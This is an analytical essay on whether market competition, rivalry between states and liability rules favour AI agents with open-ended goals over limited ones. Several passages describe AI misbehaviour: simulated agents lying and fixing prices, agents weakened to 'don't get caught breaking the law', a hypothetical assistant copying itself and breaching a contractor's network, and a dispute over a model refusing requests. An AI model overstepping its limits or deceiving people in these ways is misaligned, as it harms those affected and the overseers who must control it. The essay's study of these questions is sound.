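Suppose that two firms pay $30 to make each unit and that the price is $120 minus their total output. If both managers maximize profit, each makes 30 units and earns $900. One owner then bases three-quarters of the manager's reward on sales revenue and a quarter on profit. That manager makes 45 units. The rival expects this and cuts back to 22.5, so the first firm earns about $1,013 and the rival about $506. But the rival's owner has the same incentive. If each owner chooses the best reward scheme given the other's choice, each firm makes 36 units and earns only $648.

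When firms with somewhat different products compete by setting prices, an owner may gain by making the manager less eager for sales, because a rival that expects the firm to charge high prices will raise its own. Customers of both firms then pay more.

Either way, rivals must know the manager's goal and believe that it won't change. *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* (Alger and Weibull, 2018) surveys models in which evolution acts on what people want, and visibility matters there too. Self-interested maximizers win if preferences are private and people from a large population meet at random. If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, evolution undermines pure self-interest in virtually all games. What replaces it depends on the game, but in some early models trustworthy people can do well when others can recognize them.

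A deployer's instructions to an agent are usually private and quick to change, so rivals have little reason to count on the agent being either restrained or aggressive. A firm that wanted to benefit from showing rivals its agent's limits could publish the instructions and let an outsider verify that the agent was running on them, whereas no one can verify a human manager's intentions this way.

### Natural selection among AI agents

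In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the selection argument to AI agents. Natural selection can operate when agents vary, later versions retain traits from earlier ones, and some traits help the agents that have them spread. Hendrycks contrasted two imagined futures. In the optimistic one, a single trustworthy laboratory supplies nearly all advanced AI, and its researchers decide what the agents are like. In the other, many companies adapt agents to their own needs and copy the designs that work best.

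He expected companies to stop checking an agent's work after months without mistakes, and then to give it vaguer tasks, bank accounts and control over other agents. He also expected some to weaken its constraints, for example by replacing "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law." He thought an agent with the weaker constraint would generally do better because it can do everything the stricter agent can and has more options.

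This argument is mostly about limits on an agent's conduct rather than its goals. More options help an agent only if it uses them well. In the vending-machine simulation, the agents most willing to lie and fix prices did not reliably earn the most.

The first two conditions seem likely to hold, at least in part. Deployers write very different instructions, but many of their agents run on the same few models, so traits that come from training vary less. Copying should be more accurate than it is among ordinary firms. A company may not know which of a successful rival's habits to imitate, but it can copy an agent's instructions word for word if it can get them.

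Hendrycks also expected selection to be fast, with millions or billions of AI generations possible in a human lifetime. But selection for profit can't run faster than deployers learn which agents are profitable. If that takes three months, there are only 40 rounds of selection in ten years. Suppose one type of agent starts with half the market and grows 6 percent a round, while the other half grows 5 percent. After ten years, it would have 59 percent of the market. If it grew 20 percent a round instead, it would have more than 99 percent. Selection could be much faster inside a training program that scores every attempt at once, but there the developer decides what earns a high score.

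### When always doing the task is fatal

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which an agent can usually succeed and still die out. Each agent either does its task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment rewards doing the task in 80 percent of generations and following the rule in the other 20 percent. Every agent that made the rewarded choice produces a fixed number of copies, and the rest produce none.

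An agent that always does the task has the best chance of success, 80 percent. But if every copy in its lineage does the same, the lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards following the rule instead. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 80 percent of its copies do the task and 20 percent follow the rule, even though each copy then succeeds only 68 percent of the time on average.

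The table shows the long-run growth of a lineage if each successful agent produces two copies.

| Share of copies that do the task | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | −21% |
| 100% | Dies out |

*Darwinian Adverse Selection* (Kuhle, 2015) describes a similar mechanism with two ferries, one sound and one leaking. All the rational passengers board the sound ferry, so they drown together if it sinks. Irrational passengers board both, and some survive as long as one ferry stays afloat. The proof assumes an infinite supply of passengers, but real populations can run out. If 1,000 agents choose at random and half of them die each round, the chance that any will be left after 20 rounds is about one in a thousand. Rational agents who all choose an option that is safe 90 percent of the time have a 12 percent chance of lasting that long.

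The 80/20 result in the model by Brennan and colleagues also depends on all the copies facing the same conditions at once. If whether the task or the rule was rewarded varied independently for each copy, always doing the task would win, since about 80 percent of the copies would succeed each time, compared with 68 percent under the 80/20 split. Shared conditions are plausible for AI agents in some cases, such as when a court ruling or a scandal could lead thousands of firms to drop the same model in the same week.

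The punishment must also be severe enough to favor restraint. If an agent that made the wrong choice still produced one copy instead of none, always doing the task would again be best. So the most aggressive agents may stay ahead if the penalty is only a fine that a firm can easily afford, whereas removing an agent from the market favors some restraint.

The fastest-growing lineage isn't especially safe, either. Whenever the environment rewards conduct, 80 percent of its copies break the rule. They would do better if they could recognize which situation they were in. In the full model, agents can respond differently to different situations, and the fastest-growing lineage never chooses the task where people never reward it.

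Agents that care only about the task do best in a sandbox that rewards nothing else. A lineage that always does the task doubles each generation, while one that does it only 80 percent of the time grows by 60 percent. If the two start out equal in size, the first makes up about 99 percent of the population after 20 generations. A developer who selected agents this way would remove almost all of the second kind before any customer saw them.

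Brennan and colleagues then considered how to build an agent that avoids this problem. If the agent gives the task and the rule fixed weights, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. An agent that learns from people's responses can adopt their tradeoffs, but later training that rewards only the task can gradually undo this, especially if the agent's memory is limited. Such training can't gradually undo a hard prohibition, but a prohibition can have bad results if the rule is mistaken. Their experiments used small neural networks, so it isn't clear how closely large language models would follow this pattern.

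### Could a limited agent copy a maximizer?

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith asked whether good values can survive long-term competition even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. He discussed the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy whatever strategy their rivals use to gain resources. For example, a utilitarian competing with an agent that wants only paperclips can copy everything that agent does until the end, then use the resources to make people happy.

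Carlsmith thought the assumption might well be false in important ways. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that requires lying. An agent that protects fragile humans has a weakness its rival lacks, and one that stops to reflect may lose to one that doesn't. His most worrying case is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up one galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. Even a paperclip maximizer would prefer an agreement not to waste galaxies, but a locust gains nothing from such an agreement.

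Limited-ambition agents raise a different problem, which depends on the kind of limit. An agent with limited authority may lack permission to copy a maximizer's strategy, even if it would be useful. An agent with a limit on effort may stop before it has carried out the strategy. An agent with a limited goal may be able to copy the strategy but have no use for what it would gain.

A hypothetical agent runs a shop and has to earn its owner $50,000 a year. While the shop does this reliably, the agent has no reason to open a second one. Then a large chain moves into town, and the chance of still earning $50,000 in five years falls to 60 percent. If opening three more shops would raise it to 90 percent, an agent that maximizes its chance of meeting its target will open them. Competition has given it a reason to expand without changing its goal. The owner could prevent this by telling the agent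 to accept a 60 percent chance, or by not letting it open new shops.

Copying a maximizer may also mean giving up one's own goal for a while. If a business earns a 20 percent return each year and the owner spends three-quarters of that return, the business grows by 5 percent. A rival that reinvests everything grows by 20 percent and soon becomes much larger. To keep up, the owner would have to stop taking money out. An owner who wants a steady income from the business would have little reason to do that unless the rival threatened the income itself.

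How much a limited agent must act like a maximizer therefore depends on what it needs to protect a small holding. A shop with loyal customers may be safe beside a chain a hundred times its size. Carlsmith was less confident about armed conflict, where a few weapons may not hold off a much stronger attacker. An agent that wanted only to keep what it had might then need an arsenal nearly as large as its rival's.

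## Does rivalry between states favor agents without limits?

A state that only wants to keep what it has may still build up its forces, because no police will protect it from a stronger neighbor. Its neighbors can't be sure the buildup is defensive, so they arm too, and all can end up spending more without being any safer. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. It is a positional contest in which nobody has the authority to cap the effort, and a state that loses may cease to exist.

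Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when rivals can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI agents make the second condition likely. An agent that searches its own government's software for flaws can search a rival's software for the same flaws, and the only difference may be a line in its instructions. A state that limits its agents may therefore fail to reassure its rivals, because they can't see the limit.

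### How much power is enough?

Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states mainly want security and seek only as much power as that requires. More power can make a state less safe if others arm or form alliances against it. Suppose a state has 100 units of military strength, and two neighbors that distrust each other have 80 and 60. The state is stronger than either neighbor, but if it grows to 130 and frightens them into an alliance, it faces a combined strength of 140.

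John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never know how much power is enough. It has to guess how strong its rivals are, what they intend and how strong they will be in ten or twenty years. A state is safest when it is so strong that nobody can threaten it, so great powers seek as much power as they can get. He thought they weigh the likely losses and risks before attacking, so they do not attack at every opportunity.

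Waltz's state maximizes security, but it looks like a satisficer because more power stops helping after a certain point. Mearsheimer's state has the same goal but can't tell where that point is. Uncertainty alone justifies only a safety margin. To be sure of matching a rival that has between 80 and 120 units of power, a state needs 120, not as many as it can get. But the margin can become very large when technology changes quickly. If a rival's capability could grow twofold or twentyfold in five years, a state that prepares for twentyfold growth needs ten times as much capability as one that prepares for twofold growth.

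A state that behaves as Waltz describes would want agents that provide a set level of defense without alarming its neighbors, and it could accept a cap on all states' agents if it trusted the others to keep to it. A state that behaves as Mearsheimer describes would want the most capable agents it could get and would resist any cap that might deprive it of an advantage.

But neither theory covers how a state should instruct its subordinates. A government that wants as much power as possible still pursues it through orders that can be finished, such as "build 40 submarines" or "hold this bridge". The open-ended goal can stay with the people at the top, as it does when a firm orders a market study to increase its profit. Rivalry would favor agents with open-ended goals only if they did better than bounded agents directed by humans.

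### Why states might want open-ended agents

Speed is the most obvious reason rivalry might favor agents without limits, but it is a strong argument for giving agents more authority, not for giving them open-ended goals. Suppose an intruder needs five minutes to spread from one computer to a whole military network, and an officer needs fifteen minutes to approve a response. A defending agent that waits for approval will always be too late, but the officer could authorize it in advance to disconnect any infected computer and do nothing else. Shooting down an incoming missile is also a bounded task, even though there may be only seconds to do it.

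A state is most likely to want a maximizer for intelligence gathering and cyber operations, because this kind of military work is never finished. One more intercepted message could always be useful, and a network is never permanently secure because attackers keep looking for new ways in. An agent told to find ten software flaws a week would stop at ten even if an attacker was about to use the eleventh.

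Governments may also build agents they doubt they need, because they fear falling behind. Suppose officials see a 10 percent chance that a rival's open-ended agents would win it a war against them, a loss they rate at 1,000 units of harm. Building similar agents would remove that risk but add a 5 percent chance of an accident they rate at 500. The officials expect a loss of 100 if they wait and 25 if they build, so they build, even though they think the agents will probably make no difference. If they thought an accident had a 15 percent chance and would be as bad as losing the war, they would expect a loss of 150 from building and would wait.

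Outside enforcement is weak as well. A firm that removes its agents' limits may face a regulator or a lawsuit, but only other states can enforce limits on a powerful state. Governments began informal talks on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014 and formal ones in 2017, but by 2024 they had not agreed on a treaty.

### Why commanders might refuse them

Armies already give subordinates freedom without giving them open-ended goals. The US Army calls this mission command, and it grew out of the Prussian practice of *Auftragstaktik*. A commander explains what to achieve and why, and lets subordinates decide how. Suppose an officer has orders to hold a bridge until Thursday so that a division can cross the river. If the enemy destroys the bridge, she should look for another crossing, but she should not go on to attack the enemy's capital. She has broad authority over the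 means, but her goal ends when the division is across.

Mission command relies on trust that officers build through shared training and experience. Commanders share much less training and experience with an AI agent, so they may give it a narrower task than they would give a person.

An agent that goes beyond its orders can also start a war its government doesn't want. In 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army staged an explosion on a railway and used it as a pretext to seize Manchuria without Tokyo's authorization. The government failed to restrain them, and the conquest helped lead to a much larger war with China. But the government accepted the territory, so a state does not always punish overreach that appears to have worked.

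US rules on autonomous weapons reflect the wish for control. *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that Defense Department Directive 3000.09 defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive requires all weapon systems to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, then let it operate without a person approving each shot.

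The directive also requires autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within the time and area that commanders intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop or ask an operator for further input. These are limits on authority, and a maximizer can obey them. A drone ordered to destroy as many tanks as it can in one valley over the next two hours would be maximizing, but its task would still end.

The directive is a weaker safeguard than a law. Congress requires the defense secretary to report any change to the directive within 30 days, but as of April 2026 it had not written the directive's requirements into law. A government that believed it was losing a war could relax them quickly.

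### What the Pentagon has asked for

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for his department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The memo (Department of War, 2026) opens with a presidential order that makes it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. This stated aim has no obvious end point, so it is closer to Mearsheimer's view than to Waltz's.

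Most of the practical demands are about speed. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* describes a "30-day AI Model Parity requirement", under which the department must have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying "Speed wins; speed dominates", and reports that his AI office was to set measures of how quickly each of its main projects deployed AI. In the strategy, he wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

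The seven projects include Swarm Forge, Agent Network and Enterprise Agents, and each has a single accountable leader, a tight schedule and measurable results, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Agent Network is to develop agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Planning a campaign involves choosing many of the tasks for other people and agents, so it could bring an agent close to the open-ended goal at the top. But if the agent only proposes plans, a commander still makes the choice.

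Hegseth also ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers could no longer forbid uses that the law allows. The term gives the *department* more freedom in how it uses a model, including the freedom to give the model any goal, bounded or not.

### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic refused to accept that term in full. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the mostly undisputed facts. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario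 Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for the first and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in the second.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 3, under two laws.

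The courts have since split. In August, district court judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and struck down the designation under one of the laws. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other, 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law doesn't require the supplier to have a hostile motive. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing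 in mid-November.

The department has kept its position. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were close to replacing Claude in classified work. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader list than the two restrictions in the court record.

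### Obedient or unlimited?

Both restrictions limited what the customer could use Claude for, not what goal an agent could have, so this dispute does not show a state demanding agents without limits. A drone that finds and destroys one particular tank without asking anyone would violate the first restriction even though its task is bounded, while an agent with the open-ended goal of discovering as much as it can about a foreign navy would violate neither.

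The restrictions were also only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. The government did not say that it wanted to do what they prohibited. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement." Hegseth objected to a company having a veto over military decisions. A state can reject a supplier's limit and keep much the same limit as its own policy, which it can later drop.

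The government's legal case was largely about obedience. The government cited times Claude had refused requests, and argued that lives could be lost if the model refused during an operation. The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the government one, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models were too large and opaque for the department to evaluate as it would hardware (Boise State Public Radio, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

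A department that distrusts a model because it might refuse an order has at least as much reason to distrust one that might go beyond its orders. An opaque agent with an open-ended goal and access to weapons would be harder to predict than a Claude model that refuses a researcher's question. If the government's stated concerns are sincere, they are a reason to prefer agents that do exactly what their commanders ask. Lin doubted that they were sincere, partly because the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and other parts of the government later used its Mythos model.

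Obedience would still remove one protection, because an agent that never refuses an order will also accept an order to pursue an open-ended goal. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court majority was concerned with how Anthropic had trained Claude as well as with the contract. Suppliers that want defense contracts may therefore train their models to refuse less, and that training is much harder to reverse than a contract term.

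The dispute shows how a state can select among suppliers. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. But OpenAI claims that its contracts also forbid the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, conduct mass domestic surveillance or make high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI much like those it had punished Anthropic for, and the wording or Anthropic's public criticism may have mattered more than the limits. But Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo.

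Refusing cost Anthropic most of its defense business but didn't threaten its survival. The $200 million agreement was small for a company that, according to Freedom Bunker, was worth almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. The ban on contractors could have cost far more, and Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. A state that can make its contractors' suppliers comply has much more power over an AI developer than its own purchases would give it.

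### What China has said about human control

China's government has endorsed human control of military AI, but in terms that leave it a lot of freedom. In a 2021 position paper, it called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. In a working paper submitted to the UN talks in 2022, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon counts as unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates with no human intervention at any stage, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately, and can learn by itself and expand its capabilities beyond what people expect.

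The last condition nearly describes the kind of agent that safety researchers fear. But the ban covers only weapons that meet all five conditions, so adding an off switch would exempt a weapon. Hardly any commander would want a weapon that met all five.

These papers are diplomatic statements, not orders to the armed forces. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders know little about how much freedom its military gives AI systems. The Communist Party's insistence on absolute leadership of the military is some reason to expect tight control, since a party that worries about disloyal generals is unlikely to want agents that set their own goals. The same worry may also be a reason to automate, because software would join a coup only if someone instructed it to or it malfunctioned.

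Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel would be most useful if an agent exceeded its orders. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Washington could quickly explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. Beijing would still have to decide whether to believe this, since a state that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

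Neither arrangement limits the agents either country may build. Even sharing information is difficult under a security dilemma, because a description of how an agent fails can help a rival attack it. At a conference in November, OpenAI's Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official, advised American negotiators to pay attention to what they get in return for whatever they share.

### Deterrence by sabotage

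Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain one another without an agreement. If one state bid aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals would have reason to sabotage the project, since they could lose everything if it succeeded or if its developers lost control of it. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the model's training and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the situation between the great powers.

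If they are right, states are closer to the world Waltz described, where gaining too much power provokes a reaction that outweighs the benefits. A government would then have a selfish reason to keep its AI projects below the level at which rivals would attack them. This limit would apply to the projects, not to the goals of individual agents. A state could stay below it and still run thousands of maximizers, as long as none of them seemed likely to give the state a decisive advantage.

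The main criticism is that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails on the most important point, which is what a state knows when it has to act. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organization RAND are among those who have questioned the comparison, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, but a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds, when nobody may know how close it is. If a state watches 20 foreign AI projects a year and has a 2 percent chance of mistaking each one for a bid for dominance, it has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm a year. Acting on a false alarm could mean attacking a nuclear-armed country by mistake. A state that expects sabotage may also hide its project or hurry to finish it.

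Hendrycks and his coauthors anticipated part of this. They recommended that states say in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centers away from cities and consider inspections. They also expected rivals to begin with milder forms of sabotage, so that a mistake wouldn't immediately lead to war. Starting mildly makes the threat more believable, but a cyberattack that delays a project by a month may not deter a state that expects to win everything.

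It is particularly hard for states to reassure their rivals by limiting their agents' goals, because a satellite can photograph a data center but can't reveal the instructions of the agents running inside it. A state that relies on sabotage also needs agents that can get into its rivals' networks and stay there indefinitely, which is one of the military tasks that have no natural end.

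## Do liability and insurance make limits pay?

A state rarely has to pay for the harm its agents do abroad, but people can sue a company whose agent harms them. If the company has to pay for all of that harm, it may earn more with a restrained agent than with an ambitious one. Premise 4 of the competitive argument, that nothing else offsets the advantage of ambition, would then be false.

### Carelessness and ambition

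Suppose an agent with an open-ended goal earns a firm $30,000 a year more than an agent with a bounded task, but adds a 1 percent yearly chance of doing $5 million of harm to other people. The expected harm is $50,000 a year. A firm that pays none of it gains $30,000 a year by choosing the open-ended agent, while the firm and its potential victims together lose $20,000 a year on average.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for the harm however careful it was. It would expect to lose $50,000 to gain $30,000, so it would pick the bounded agent. Under negligence, the firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court expects firms to test their agents and restrict access to customer records, a firm that did both owes nothing, even if the open-ended goal led to the harm.

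The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 that negligence gives people a reason to do something carefully but not to do less of it, because courts seldom ask how much of an activity was worthwhile. A driver who obeys every rule isn't negligent for taking a pointless trip, though every extra mile adds some risk. An agent that keeps looking for more profit is in the same position, because the risk grows with the number of actions it takes, even if each one is careful.

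A court could in principle find the choice of goal negligent. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a firm is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Choosing the bounded agent would have cost $30,000 and prevented $50,000 of expected harm, so the firm was negligent under this test. But to prove this, the victim would need to know what a bounded agent would have earned and how much safer it would have been, and the firm may never have tried one. Negligence law might therefore apply in a glaring case, such as an agent instructed to do whatever it takes, but only strict liability routinely affects the choice, because the firm makes the comparison itself and nobody has to prove it in court.

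Under strict liability, limits pay only if they reduce a firm's expected liability by more than they reduce its profit. If the open-ended agent added only a 0.5 percent chance of harm, the expected loss would be $25,000 and the firm would run it.

### A firm with little to lose

If a firm with only $1 million owes its victims $5 million, it goes bankrupt and they never receive the other $4 million. It expects to lose only $10,000 a year from the open-ended agent, so it runs that agent. In this example, every firm with less than $3 million to lose does the same. Small firms could then undercut wealthy ones that restrain their agents, and a wealthy firm could respond by moving its agents into a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

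Compulsory insurance can correct this. Suppose the law requires every deployer to carry $5 million of cover. An insurer that knows which agent a firm runs would charge about $50,000 more a year for the open-ended one. That exceeds the extra earnings, so even the firm with $1 million picks the bounded agent. Voluntary insurance wouldn't work, because the firm wouldn't pay $50,000 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000.

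A flat premium removes the benefit. If half of all firms run each kind of agent, and the bounded kind never does any harm, an insurer breaks even by charging everyone $25,000. A firm pays this whichever agent it runs, so it does better to run the unbounded kind and earn the extra $30,000. As firms switch, the premium rises toward $50,000, and those that keep bounded agents pay for harm that other firms' agents do. The firm with $1 million has even less reason to use a bounded agent than it had without insurance, because it no longer risks its own money.

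Any difference in premium above $30,000 is enough, so the insurer doesn't have to measure the risk exactly. But it needs to know the agent's instructions throughout the year, and a deployer can change them the day after the policy starts.

Insurers have priced risk this way for buildings, grading how rigorously American communities enforce building codes and setting prices accordingly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that this is why state and local governments almost always adopt model codes, even though the codes have no legal force of their own. Agents are harder to insure than buildings in one respect, because they can be changed within a minute.

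### What the law covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, comes fairly close to strict liability for AI agents. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes a defect. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) adds that the rules cover cloud services and treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

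The directive puts much less pressure on the choice of goal than the example does. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an agent that meets this standard can do harm without anyone owing compensation. The maker also escapes liability if the defect couldn't have been discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, which could matter for models that behave in ways their developers didn't expect.

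Liability falls mainly on the manufacturer, but the deployer usually sets the goal. A deployer counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product and puts it into service. An instruction to "increase profit" would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the developer of a general-purpose agent should have foreseen it. But the developer may have a reason to make its agents safe even for deployers who give them open-ended goals, because courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use when they judge whether a product is defective.

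Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury or damage to private property or data. A supplier that loses money because an agent lied to it cannot claim, and Hugging Face could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the July break-in. Companies may have claims under other national laws.

EU countries have been slow to write the directive into national law. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, twelve had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its act on October 27. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German parliament also asked the government to examine compulsory liability insurance for the EU representatives of foreign manufacturers. The request isn't binding and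 doesn't address how insurers should set premiums.

The European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault led to harm from AI. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the center-right argued that the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has passed its own rules, which let courts presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant shows otherwise, and let victims claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

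Since January 2026, California's AB 316 (Civil Code section 1714.46) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Without this rule, a firm might have gained a legal advantage by giving its agent more freedom. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted". It leaves the negligence standard in place, so a careful deployer with an overambitious agent may still owe no damages.

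Air Canada tried a similar excuse in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Its chatbot had told a customer that he could apply for the lower bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so even this well-known ruling is based on negligence. The ruling also doesn't bind other courts.

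Suppliers can face claims too. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a judge let a job applicant's discrimination case proceed against Workday, whose software screened applications for employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent but did not decide whether it had discriminated.

Courts sometimes let deployers keep what their software earns by extreme behavior. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault at an exchange. The exchange canceled the trades, and Singapore's highest court held that this broke its contract with the program's owner. To decide whether the owner had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the software.

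### Finding the agent responsible

All these rules require someone to trace the harm to the firm. If the open-ended agent's victims could do so only half the time, the firm's expected payment would fall from $50,000 to $25,000. The agent would then be worth running even for a firm that could pay damages in full.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which tracing fails. A man lets his AI assistant improve his internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

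Arbel and colleagues argue that the law must be able to link each action to a human and to pick out an agent with stable goals that it can penalize directly. They propose a kind of company, the "A-corp", that humans own and AIs run. It could act legally only by presenting a digital certificate, which would identify its owners. They expect the AIs in charge to avoid breaking the law because damages would use up money and computing power that the AIs need for their goals.

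An agent can break into a network without a certificate, although investigators could still look for the A-corp paying for its computing power. Penalties may also deter satisficers less than maximizers. If an agent has to earn its owner $50,000 a year and has $2 million in reserve, a $500,000 fine hardly affects its chance of meeting the target. But an agent that is sure to meet its target also has little reason to break the law.

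### What insurers exclude

Many insurers are responding to uncertainty about AI by refusing to cover it. In January 2026, a unit of the data company Verisk published standard policy forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability insurance. Many leading insurers have filed to adopt them, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim attributable to anyone's use of AI.

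Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report, adds that Verisk is considering an exclusion for agents. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risks are "silent", meaning the policy neither includes nor excludes them. Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to insurers in October that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere.

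*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber insurers have mostly been clarifying what they cover without adding exclusions. But these policies usually pay for a security event such as a break-in. If an agent makes a costly decision while acting as designed and using access its owner gave it, some insurers may decide that this isn't a cyber loss, which could leave a firm without cover when its agent overreaches. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells evidence that underwriters can use to price AI risk, so she benefits if they see a gap.

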